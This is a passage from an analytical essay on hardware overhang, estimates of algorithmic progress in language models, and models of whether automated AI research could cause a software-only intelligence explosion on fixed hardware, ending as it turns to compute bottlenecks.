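AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. A modern training cluster fits this definition, but its surplus arises differently from the one Shulman and Sandberg imagined in 2010, which builds up over years as chips get cheaper while researchers look for the right program. Today, a developer buys the chips to create the program, so the surplus exists even if the software arrives as early as possible.

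This weakens the case for a soft early singularity. In the 2010 argument, software that comes early has hardly any spare hardware to run on at first. But if the first human-level AI is a large neural network that needs no more computation to run than GPT-4 did, hundreds of thousands of copies could run from the start.

A delay would still increase that number. If a model like GPT-4 had arrived ten years after hardware made it affordable, the same budget would have bought a cluster 32 times as powerful, assuming price-performance doubled every two years. That cluster could have trained the model in under four days and then run almost ten million copies.

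The surplus hardware also has different owners in the two cases. When ordinary hardware is cheap, anyone who gets the program can run it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes a worst case in which a personal computer is enough to create superhuman AI. A training cluster, by contrast, belongs to a company or to a cloud provider that rents it out. That makes the surplus easier to monitor, but it also gives one developer a large AI workforce before its competitors have one.

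### Whether the hardware would be waiting

An obvious objection to the 2010 argument is that nobody leaves valuable hardware idle for ten years. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) notes a strong historical trend of people fully using new computing hardware once it becomes available. It adds that even if engineers could build affordable chips to run models with 10^15 parameters, nobody would adopt them unless someone could train such models. So companies may not build specialised hardware for AI that nobody can build yet.

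Recent demand supports the objection. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, the world's capacity to run a given model is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that AI providers process is growing about tenfold. The comparison is uncertain because many of those tokens may come from small models that need little compute. Still, companies that are limiting their customers' use at peak times don't have many idle chips.

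The usual reply is that chips already in use can be reassigned. An overhang requires hardware that people can divert to AI, which includes chips that run recommendation systems or older chatbots. If a new model does more valuable work, its developer can switch its own chips to that model and outbid other users for theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI hardware is still outside the top laboratories, so a developer would have many chips to bid for.

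I think this reply works for the developer's own chips, which it can reassign quickly, but less well for everyone else's. Other companies have contracts and customers, and prices would rise as the developer bought more. Some hardware might be unsuitable, especially if the breakthrough needs a different kind of chip.

A better version of the objection accepts that the chips could be switched to new work, but doubts that the world would be unprepared. If people put new hardware to use as soon as they can, they will run weaker AI on it. As the title of *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* suggests, millions of copies of less capable systems would already be at work before the first human-level one. Replacing them with the new model would be a smaller change than going from no AI workers to millions, though how much smaller depends on how good the earlier models were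 at research.

### Whether more copies mean faster progress

Sandberg's explanation for late software weakens his conclusion, because the bottleneck that delays the software should also slow the explosion afterwards. If 10,000 people can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten, it isn't clear why 10,000 copies of an AI could.

The economist Phil Trammell makes a similar point about automated research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that extra copies may duplicate each other's work, as in Jones's equation, and can't remove the wait when an experiment's steps must happen in order.

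Running AI faster addresses this problem better than running more copies. Salamon (2011) pointed out that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware by the time the software arrives to run AI at far more than human speed. A researcher who thinks fifty times faster can go through a chain of insights in a fiftieth of the time, even if each one depends on the last. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects millions of AI copies that take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. But faster thinking doesn't reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. If training runs that nobody can shorten take up half of a one-year project, the project will still take more than six months however fast the researcher thinks.

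The number of copies could also be much smaller. AI developers increasingly improve results by letting a model do more computation on each problem. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this changes the consequences of a new model, because it shifts costs from training to use. If each copy needs a hundred times as much computation to reach human level, Davidson's 300,000 copies become 3,000. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* adds that the first human-level systems would then cost more to run. This would resemble Shulman and Sandberg's early case, where human-level AI is scarce and expensive at first.

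The scarcity might not last long. Sandberg expected an early explosion to begin at the pace of hardware, but the feedback loop through software could be faster, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this loop might be enough for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If better software halved the computation per copy each year, those 3,000 copies would become 96,000 in five years. Hardware that doubles in price-performance every two years would take ten years to allow the same increase.

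## How fast software has improved compared with hardware

An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips needs software that keeps improving quickly without new hardware. Many people say that software is the bottleneck in AI, but they can mean three different things:

- Human-level AI needs a method that nobody has found yet, and no amount of hardware can make up for it.
- Software improves more slowly than hardware.
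- Better software could get much more out of the chips that already exist.

Someone who thinks AI still needs a method nobody has found will expect progress to stall, while someone who thinks developers use today's chips inefficiently will expect progress to speed up once AI does the research.

Benchmark results can help show whether AI systems lack an essential method, because a system that lacks one should stop improving somewhere. Comparing software progress with hardware progress requires a growth rate for each. It's harder to estimate how much more today's chips could do with better software, because developers have usually improved their software and bought more chips at the same time.

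### How researchers measure software progress

Researchers choose a level of performance and track how much computation it takes to train a model that reaches it. If reaching a test score takes 10^24 operations one year and 2.5 × 10^23 the next, software has become four times as efficient.

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about the same amount of training computation, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares this improvement with how much extra computation raises the scores of GPT models, and finds that software efficiency grew by a factor of two to five each year. This growth includes gains from better training data, although many researchers call all of it "algorithmic progress".

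Software's estimated share of the improvement depends on the level of performance chosen for the comparison. As Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains, an old method can often reach an easy target with a bit more computation, so software seems to have contributed little. The same method might need an enormous amount of computation to reach a hard target, in which case software gets nearly all of the credit.

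Before modern language models, software and hardware seemed to improve at similar rates. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites Grace's 2013 study of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. She thought this estimate was probably optimistic, since people tend to measure fields that are improving quickly.

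Hernandez and Brown found faster progress in image recognition. By 2019, matching AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, took 1/44 of the original computation. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, whereas a doubling under Moore's law takes about two years.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models. It uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two tests of text prediction, and finds that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

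Anson Ho, the lead author, has since become less confident in this number. With updated data, the interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The statistical model also assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, an assumption he now calls clearly false.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used broader data, the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They scored each model with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on a different scale. They then separated software from computation in three steps:

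1. They compared models that used the same training recipe but different amounts of computation. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of computation.
2. They took the most capable models over time and subtracted the improvement that extra computation explained. The rest came to 0.297 a year.
3. They converted this into an equivalent saving in computation, e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

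Software efficiency grew about sixfold a year, but the plausible range runs from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the first step, because the researchers had enough data for only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama. The first two imply four- or fivefold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and his co-authors are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

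*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Shulman's Singularity Institute), gives the highest of the well-known estimates. Scher tracked the least computation that any model had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. The median level implies a 16-fold gain each year, and an average weighted by his own judgement implies about 60-fold.

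Scher's detailed results range from about twofold a year at one level to about 30,000-fold at another. A critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, caused the high figures. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16. He forecast a 20-fold improvement for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

### Why the estimates differ

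Scher measured catch-up progress, his term for how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. An intelligence explosion depends more on frontier progress, which is how much more capable the best models could become with the same amount of computation.

Catching up can be much easier, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation. Researchers usually count only the small model's computation, so distillation looks like a huge gain in software efficiency even though someone had to train the large model first.

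The estimates also differ in the years and parts of training they include. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covered only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's data also reflect post-training, which includes teaching a model to reason through a problem before answering, a method that spread after the 2024 study's data end. Developers have also become better at preparing models for particular benchmarks, which probably makes recent progress look faster than it is.

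Similar estimates of algorithmic progress may not confirm each other, because they can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three such estimates, all close to threefold or fourfold a year. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) and concerns the cost of running models rather than training them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance was falling five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold.

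Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and found that methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or between three and four times as efficient each year.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025 (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026). Efficiency rose by a factor of only 1.57 a year, perhaps partly because the models were too small to benefit from some of the methods.

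| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | The most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× for the author's forecast of 20× |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

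The narrow range for Patel and Han reflects only the noise in their experiment, not whether the result applies to larger models.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether software alone could sustain an explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in his answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

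### Software's share of the growth

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If software efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 3 × 5 = 15-fold. Because the factors multiply, the usual way to divide the credit is to compare their logarithms:

software's share = ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 5) ≈ 41%

With sixfold software progress, the share rises to 53%. With Ho's best guess of tenfold, it is 59%.

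Better hardware explains only part of the rest, because developers also spend more on each training run. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If training computation grows fivefold in a year, higher spending must account for the remaining factor of about 3.4.

| Source of growth in effective compute | Software at 3× a year | Software at 6× a year |
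|---|---|---|
| Better software | 41% | 53% |
| Cheaper computation | 15% | 12% |
| Higher spending | 45% | 36% |

(The columns add up to 101% because of rounding.)

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar calculation with annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. Their product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold increase in effective compute a year.

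For large language models, software has probably improved considerably faster than hardware. Even the 1.57-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured in small models is slightly larger than the yearly gain in the price-performance of AI chips. If software seems to lag, that may be because people compare it with the total growth in computation, which comes more from higher spending than from better chips.

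Mertens and colleagues give software a much smaller role in the best models, attributing 80% to 90% of those models' performance to the amount of training computation. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data from the first period, while shared methods contributed a 7.5-fold gain.

The choice of starting point exaggerates the contrast. GPT-4 came out during the same period as Llama 2 but used more than 20 times as much computation, so starting from GPT-4 would have shown a much smaller increase. Mertens and colleagues also found that, among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a modest score on their benchmark fell 50-fold. Software can greatly reduce the computation needed for an existing capability while extra computation still produces most of the gains in the most capable models.

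### Gains that appear only at large scale

These growth rates don't show how fast software would improve if developers stopped adding hardware. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies that language-model software became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

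Gundlach and colleagues started with a small language model and removed recent improvements one at a time, such as changes to how the model tracks word order. Most of these improvements had made training less than twice as efficient, and together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Even after adding published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain only a gain of less than a hundredfold.

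Next they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the neural network design behind today's language models, and the LSTM was the leading design before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

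Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers had produced a 352-fold gain. Dividing the budget better between model size and training text multiplied that by another 3.7, a factor that also depends on scale. In total, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

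A decade or so of software progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain for a model trained with 10^16 operations. Moore's law would give a 32-fold gain in ten years. The claim that software improves more slowly than hardware may therefore be true of small models, though it looks false for the largest ones.

The rate of software improvement is also difficult to state because it depends on the baseline. Once researchers had invented the transformer, every increase in the training budget widened its lead over the LSTM, even if they invented nothing else. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same further improvement, which doubles efficiency at every size. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year compared with the LSTM, but doesn't grow at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

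If developers stopped adding computation, this part of measured software progress would stop too. They would keep the gains that today's large computing budgets have already made possible, but further progress would have to come from new ideas or better data. A forecast that continues a threefold or sixfold yearly gain on fixed hardware assumes that all past gains came from researchers' ideas. New ideas might also be harder to find, since a method that helps only at large scale can look useless in a small experiment.

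The evidence for this is only suggestive. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so applying their results to the compute budgets of 2023 requires extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also included inventions only up to 2023, before reasoning models, and relied on other people's estimates of the effect of better data.

Better data may be the main way to make progress on fixed hardware. In Patel and Han's experiment, which fixed training at 10^19 operations, replacing the 2019 training text with the 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, while replacing the model's design and training recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. But most of the improvement came from selecting better text from the same crawl of the web, and the gains from doing that are limited. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection matters less for large models,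 which have the capacity to learn from worse text.

Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved during a year when training computation grew little, which is more direct evidence that existing chips can do more. A new design as important as the transformer could also bring a large immediate gain, because today's training clusters are already big enough to benefit. Anson Ho doubts that such ideas are easy to find, because if they were, researchers would probably have found them already. He still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve software 100,000-fold in a single year.

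### Whether a method is missing

Rapid progress in software doesn't show that current methods can lead to human-level AI, since researchers might be perfecting an approach that can't. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, believes language models are such an approach. He argues that predicting text doesn't teach a system how the physical world works. In his view, AI needs a world model, which it would learn largely from video and other sensory data and use to predict the results of its actions. He left Meta in 2025 to found a company that develops world models.

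The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data. He thinks developers need to combine them with systems that, like ordinary computer programs, manipulate explicit symbols and rules.

Their opponents can point to benchmark scores that keep rising, in some cases faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, including METR's time horizon. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 on the index by September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

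These results are strong evidence against the idea that language models had hit a wall by 2024, but weaker evidence about the abilities that LeCun and Marcus consider missing. The three measures that accelerated focus on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have trained their models heavily. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools. The lack of acceleration may mean the recent gains don't carry over to unfamiliar conditions, but there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could be hard to detect.

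The two sides can also disagree about what counts as a new method. Reasoning models still predict text, but developers train them differently and give them more computation for each problem. A supporter of language models can call this an extension of the existing approach, while a critic can say that something was missing in 2023. Marcus has argued that models that solve problems by writing and running code support his case, because the code supplies the symbols and rules. If he is right, developers may be adding the missing method without changing their minds about it.

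There may also be a gap in how much data a system needs to learn something. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples, and thinks developers have mostly given them broader and better data. A person encounters well under a billion words while growing up, whereas a large model trains on trillions of tokens. Patel's view fits the finding that data contributed more than model design, although that experiment didn't test how efficiently the models learned.

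An AI could lack any of these abilities and still do much of the work of AI research, because a large part of it is writing code and running experiments that a program can score. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find better training data by trying many alternatives and keeping whatever works. But if the missing ability is the one people used to invent the transformer, automated research might produce mostly small improvements like the ones that Gundlach and colleagues undid one at a time.

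## Eth and Davidson's model of an explosion on fixed hardware

Small improvements could still add up to an explosion if each one helped AI find the next one sooner. In March 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined that possibility in a report for Forethought, a non-profit research group. They asked whether better software alone could keep speeding up progress if AI took over every task in AI research, from choosing the questions to testing the results, and nobody added more chips.

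Eth and Davidson put the probability of an explosion on fixed hardware at between 30% and 60%, provided that people don't deliberately slow things down. Whether one happens depends mostly on r, which measures the returns to software research.

### The threshold at r = 1

Eth and Davidson explain the feedback with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easiest ideas are gone by then, so the next doubling takes more papers, and everything depends on how many more:

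- If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress slows down.
- If each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, two researchers write the next three in a month and a half, and four researchers finish the following doubling in about five weeks. Progress speeds up, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

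Research gets harder in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

The number r expresses this more generally. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the cumulative amount of research doubles. If S is software efficiency and R is all the research that anyone has done so far, then

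S is proportional to R^r

For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. On fixed chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to S, so there are twice as many of them to do the work. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the change in the doubling time:

time for one doubling ÷ time for the doubling before it = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

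This ratio is below 1 whenever r is above 1.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for infinitely many doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.4 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 9.2 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | no limit |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | no limit |

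The totals are finite because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor. At r = 2 they are 1 month, 0.71 months, 0.5 months and so on, which add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 months.

In the equation dA/dt = k × A^p, the exponent p equals 2 − 1/r. So Ana, who expected AI to become a hundred times as capable by 2038, believes r is 2. Ben, who expected the same by 2071, believes r is two-thirds.

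Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. At r = 0.7, if the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings make software about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the current yearly growth in AI capacity from software, better chips and higher spending combined. The growth would also start from AI that can already do all AI research.

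No real explosion could follow the equation to infinity. At r = 2, the equation implies that after twenty doublings software would be a million times as efficient, and the next doubling would take 42 minutes. Software efficiency must have a ceiling, because signals take time to travel between chips and a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs. At that ceiling, more research achieves nothing and r is zero. Growth starts to slow as soon as r falls below 1, which could happen long before software reaches the ceiling.

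### How they estimate r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If both grow exponentially, r is roughly software's growth rate divided by that of research effort. For example, the median type of algorithm has become about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7% a year. That implies an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson give this estimate little weight.

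They rely more on a study of image recognition by Epoch AI, which used the number of people publishing in the field as a measure of research effort. Each doubling of effort came with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields vary widely:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources) | 1.1 |
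| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |

None of these estimates is for language models, but a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggested that r is at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

Eth and Davidson raised the estimate to between 1 and 4, because the study left out improvements made after the main training run and the value of smarter AI. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers on fixed hardware can't keep running more and larger experiments.

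Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published that August, make these adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces smarter models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
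| Researchers can't exploit new, larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| The easiest improvements run out before AI takes over research | 1.2 |

Eth and Davidson treat r as equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, which gives a probability of nearly 60% that r is above 1.

Because 1.2 is close to the threshold, changing almost any adjustment could reverse the result. The doubling for smarter models matters most, since without it r would be well below 1. It is based on small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5.

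Davidson and Houlden checked how much depends on this guess by making a separate estimate that counts only reductions in the computation needed to run AI. They got a value between 1 and 2, but this leaves out the two deductions for fixed hardware, which would reduce it to between about 0.4 and 0.8. The case for an explosion therefore depends heavily on smarter AI researchers being worth much more than ones that need less computation to run. That seems likely, since most of AI's economic value has come from new abilities, but nobody has measured how many extra copies a given improvement in ability is worth.

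The deduction for hardware scale may also be too small. It comes from comparing two estimates for image recognition, in which efficiency doubled every 9 months overall but every 16 months at a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gain they could explain in language models came from changes that help more as training runs get larger.

### Greenblatt's estimate from language models

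In an online discussion, Ryan Greenblatt put the probability that a software-driven explosion is feasible at roughly 50%. He was thinking of a gain in effective compute at least 500 times larger than the existing trend would bring, which is about five years' worth of software progress. He started from rough figures for language models instead of image recognition:

- Software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year.
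- The hardware available for research grows fourfold a year.
- Research labour grows 1.6-fold a year, after an allowance for larger teams being less efficient.
- Labour has a weight of 0.6 in producing research, and computation has a weight of 0.4. This is based on a guess that researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the computation.

Another participant found a mistake in how Greenblatt combined these figures. In the corrected version, the logarithm of research input grows by 0.84 a year (0.6 × ln 1.6 + 0.4 × ln 4) and that of efficiency by 1.25. Dividing 1.25 by 0.84 gives 1.5. On fixed hardware only labour would keep growing, so multiplying by labour's weight of 0.6 gives 0.9, just below the threshold for an explosion.

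If efficiency grows fourfold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the result is 0.99. Davidson argued that each doubling of training efficiency has about the same effect as two doublings of labour, because it makes the AI smarter as well as cheaper. This would raise the result from 0.9 to 1.8. Greenblatt largely accepted the argument, and after the exchange he thought the probability might be about 60%.

Greenblatt used different data from Epoch AI's study, but the value of smarter AI again determined the answer. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because he took that part of the argument from Davidson.

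### How fast and how large

If r is above 1, progress would accelerate at first, but r alone doesn't determine how much progress would happen before it slowed down. Davidson and Houlden simulated this using r and three other inputs.

The simulation begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 AI copies of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labour by 900 but speeds up software progress by much less, because the copies duplicate work and share the same chips for experiments. Most estimates of the speed-up, from surveys of AI researchers and other rough methods, fall between 5 and 28 times. The simulation uses a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI would already have found some of the easier improvements.

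The same two obstacles weaken the feedback later. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, compared with 89% in the simpler model.

The limit on how efficient software can become is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in thirty years of learning, and suppose that the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train. Software could then become about 10,000 times as efficient just by matching the brain. They think AI could go much further, because it can learn from far more data, all of it relevant, and because brain cells signal slowly and can learn only from their neighbours. In total, they allow for efficiency gains of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year.

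In the online comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one author agreed that the real uncertainty about this ceiling is much wider. A higher ceiling would make very dramatic explosions more likely, and a lower one would end explosions sooner.

The simulation gives these probabilities:

| AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
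| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

These are years of overall progress, which includes both software and computation. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently contributed half of that progress and has doubled every three months, by a measure that includes the value of smarter AI. Three years of overall progress from software alone therefore requires six years of software progress at the recent rate, or 24 doublings.

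The 57% is not the probability that progress keeps accelerating. With every input at its median, their formula produces 26 doublings in the first year, equivalent to just over three years of overall progress. The first doubling takes about 11 days. The doubling time falls only to about 10 days, then rises to more than a month by the end of the year. If software progress stayed at eight times its old speed, there would be 32 doublings. In this median case, nearly all of the speed comes from the sudden increase in research labour, and the feedback mostly determines how long that speed lasts.

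Making ten years of progress in one year is more demanding. It takes about 80 doublings, so the ceiling must be more than ten orders of magnitude away and r must stay high until software gets close to it. Davidson and Houlden think that even faster progress, such as 30 years' worth in one, would require a completely new approach to AI.

Greenblatt guesses that six years' worth of AI progress, a millionfold increase in effective compute, could turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts into 30 million, each thinking four times as fast. The gap in ability between them and a top human expert would be nearly three times the gap between a top expert and a typical one.

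The sudden start is a simplification, since AI will probably take over research gradually. In a version where the speed-up builds over five years, the probability of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. This is probably because Davidson and Houlden start that version earlier, when r is higher and the ceiling is further away. Both versions assume the company never pauses to check whether its AI is safe or to understand what it has built.

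### The time needed to train new models

In the toy example, a new idea improves the AI workforce immediately, but in practice developers often have to train a new model first, and training the most capable models takes months. If every model took three months to train, there could be only four generations a year, however good the ideas were.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit within 20 months. At 75%, they will fit within eight months.

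An efficiency gain that a company uses to shorten training runs can't also make the model smarter. In an earlier toy model, Davidson found that the need to retrain could make the step from automated research to strongly superhuman AI take up to three times as long. Developers could avoid some of the delay by improving a model after its main training run, or by giving it better tools.

Davidson and Houlden also ran their simulation with an allowance for retraining. Whenever the pace of software progress doubles, the length of a training run has to halve, which uses up one doubling of efficiency. If the pace would have doubled after five doublings of efficiency, it now takes six. With this change, the probability of three years of progress in one year rises only from 56% to 57%, and the probability of ten years from 17% to 19%. The probabilities don't fall, because the rule also works in reverse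 when progress slows. Developers can then use longer training runs, which softens the slowdown.

The rule sets no minimum length for a training run, although training involves many steps that have to happen in order. The omission has little effect in the typical case, where doublings never take much less than ten days, but a larger one in the fastest simulations, where a doubling would take hours. The probabilities of the most extreme outcomes may therefore be too high.

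### What remains of Thorstad's objection

In 2024, before either study came out, Thorstad argued that ideas would keep getting harder to find even if AI did the research. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the difficulty comes from the pond, not the person fishing.

This argument can't rule out an explosion when r is above 1, because r already includes the rising difficulty of research. At r = 1.2, after ten doublings of efficiency, the next doubling takes more than 300 times as much research as the first one did. Progress is still faster than at the start, because the AI workforce is 1,024 times as large. Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement. He's right, but the workforce grows over the same cycles. He also acknowledges that some models of an explosion, including an earlier one by Davidson,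 include diminishing returns.

In his own example of the semiconductor industry, r was high even though research productivity fell steeply. Eth and Davidson report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for graphics processors. These figures are probably too high, because manufacturers also improved through practice and larger production runs.

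Thorstad's stronger objection is about how long the growth can last. Chalmers had supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater ability led to the computer, while most people designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replied that one case from early computing is weak evidence about later progress, when the easy discoveries are gone.

The same criticism applies to r. The main estimate comes from a decade of image recognition, beginning in 2012 when the modern approach was new, but the simulation applies it to software that may become many orders of magnitude more efficient. Davidson and Houlden partly allow for this by making r fall steadily to zero as software approaches its ceiling, though they say the real decline could easily be faster or slower. Even on their assumption, if r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is eleven orders of magnitude away, r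 falls below 1 before software efficiency has improved by two orders of magnitude.

Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction. This is compatible with an r above 1, because r measures how much research AI can do rather than how intelligent it is. But the same pattern means that an explosion in research capacity might bring a much smaller rise in intelligence. The hypothesis he rejects involves machines that exceed people by about as much as people exceed mice. Someone could agree with him that this is unlikely and still expect three years of AI progress in one year.

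His argument about bottlenecks also still holds. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. In AI research the slow part could be the experiments, which must share a fixed stock of chips while the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold or more.

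## Whether a shortage of computation would stop the feedback

AI research needs experiments because a new training method can seem promising in theory and still fail when someone trains a model with it. A million automated researchers could think of far more experiments than a company's chips could run, so most of the researchers would be waiting to use the chips.

Experiments already use most of the computation in AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development computation in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly shape a public product.

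People who think software alone could drive an explosion reply that good researchers waste fewer experiments. They can think harder about which experiments to run, try an idea on a small model first, and use the result to predict how a large model would behave. A million automated researchers might do this well enough to learn far more from the same chips.

### How easily labour can replace computation

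Economists express this disagreement as a single number, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily research labour can replace computation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula for it, the constant-elasticity production function:

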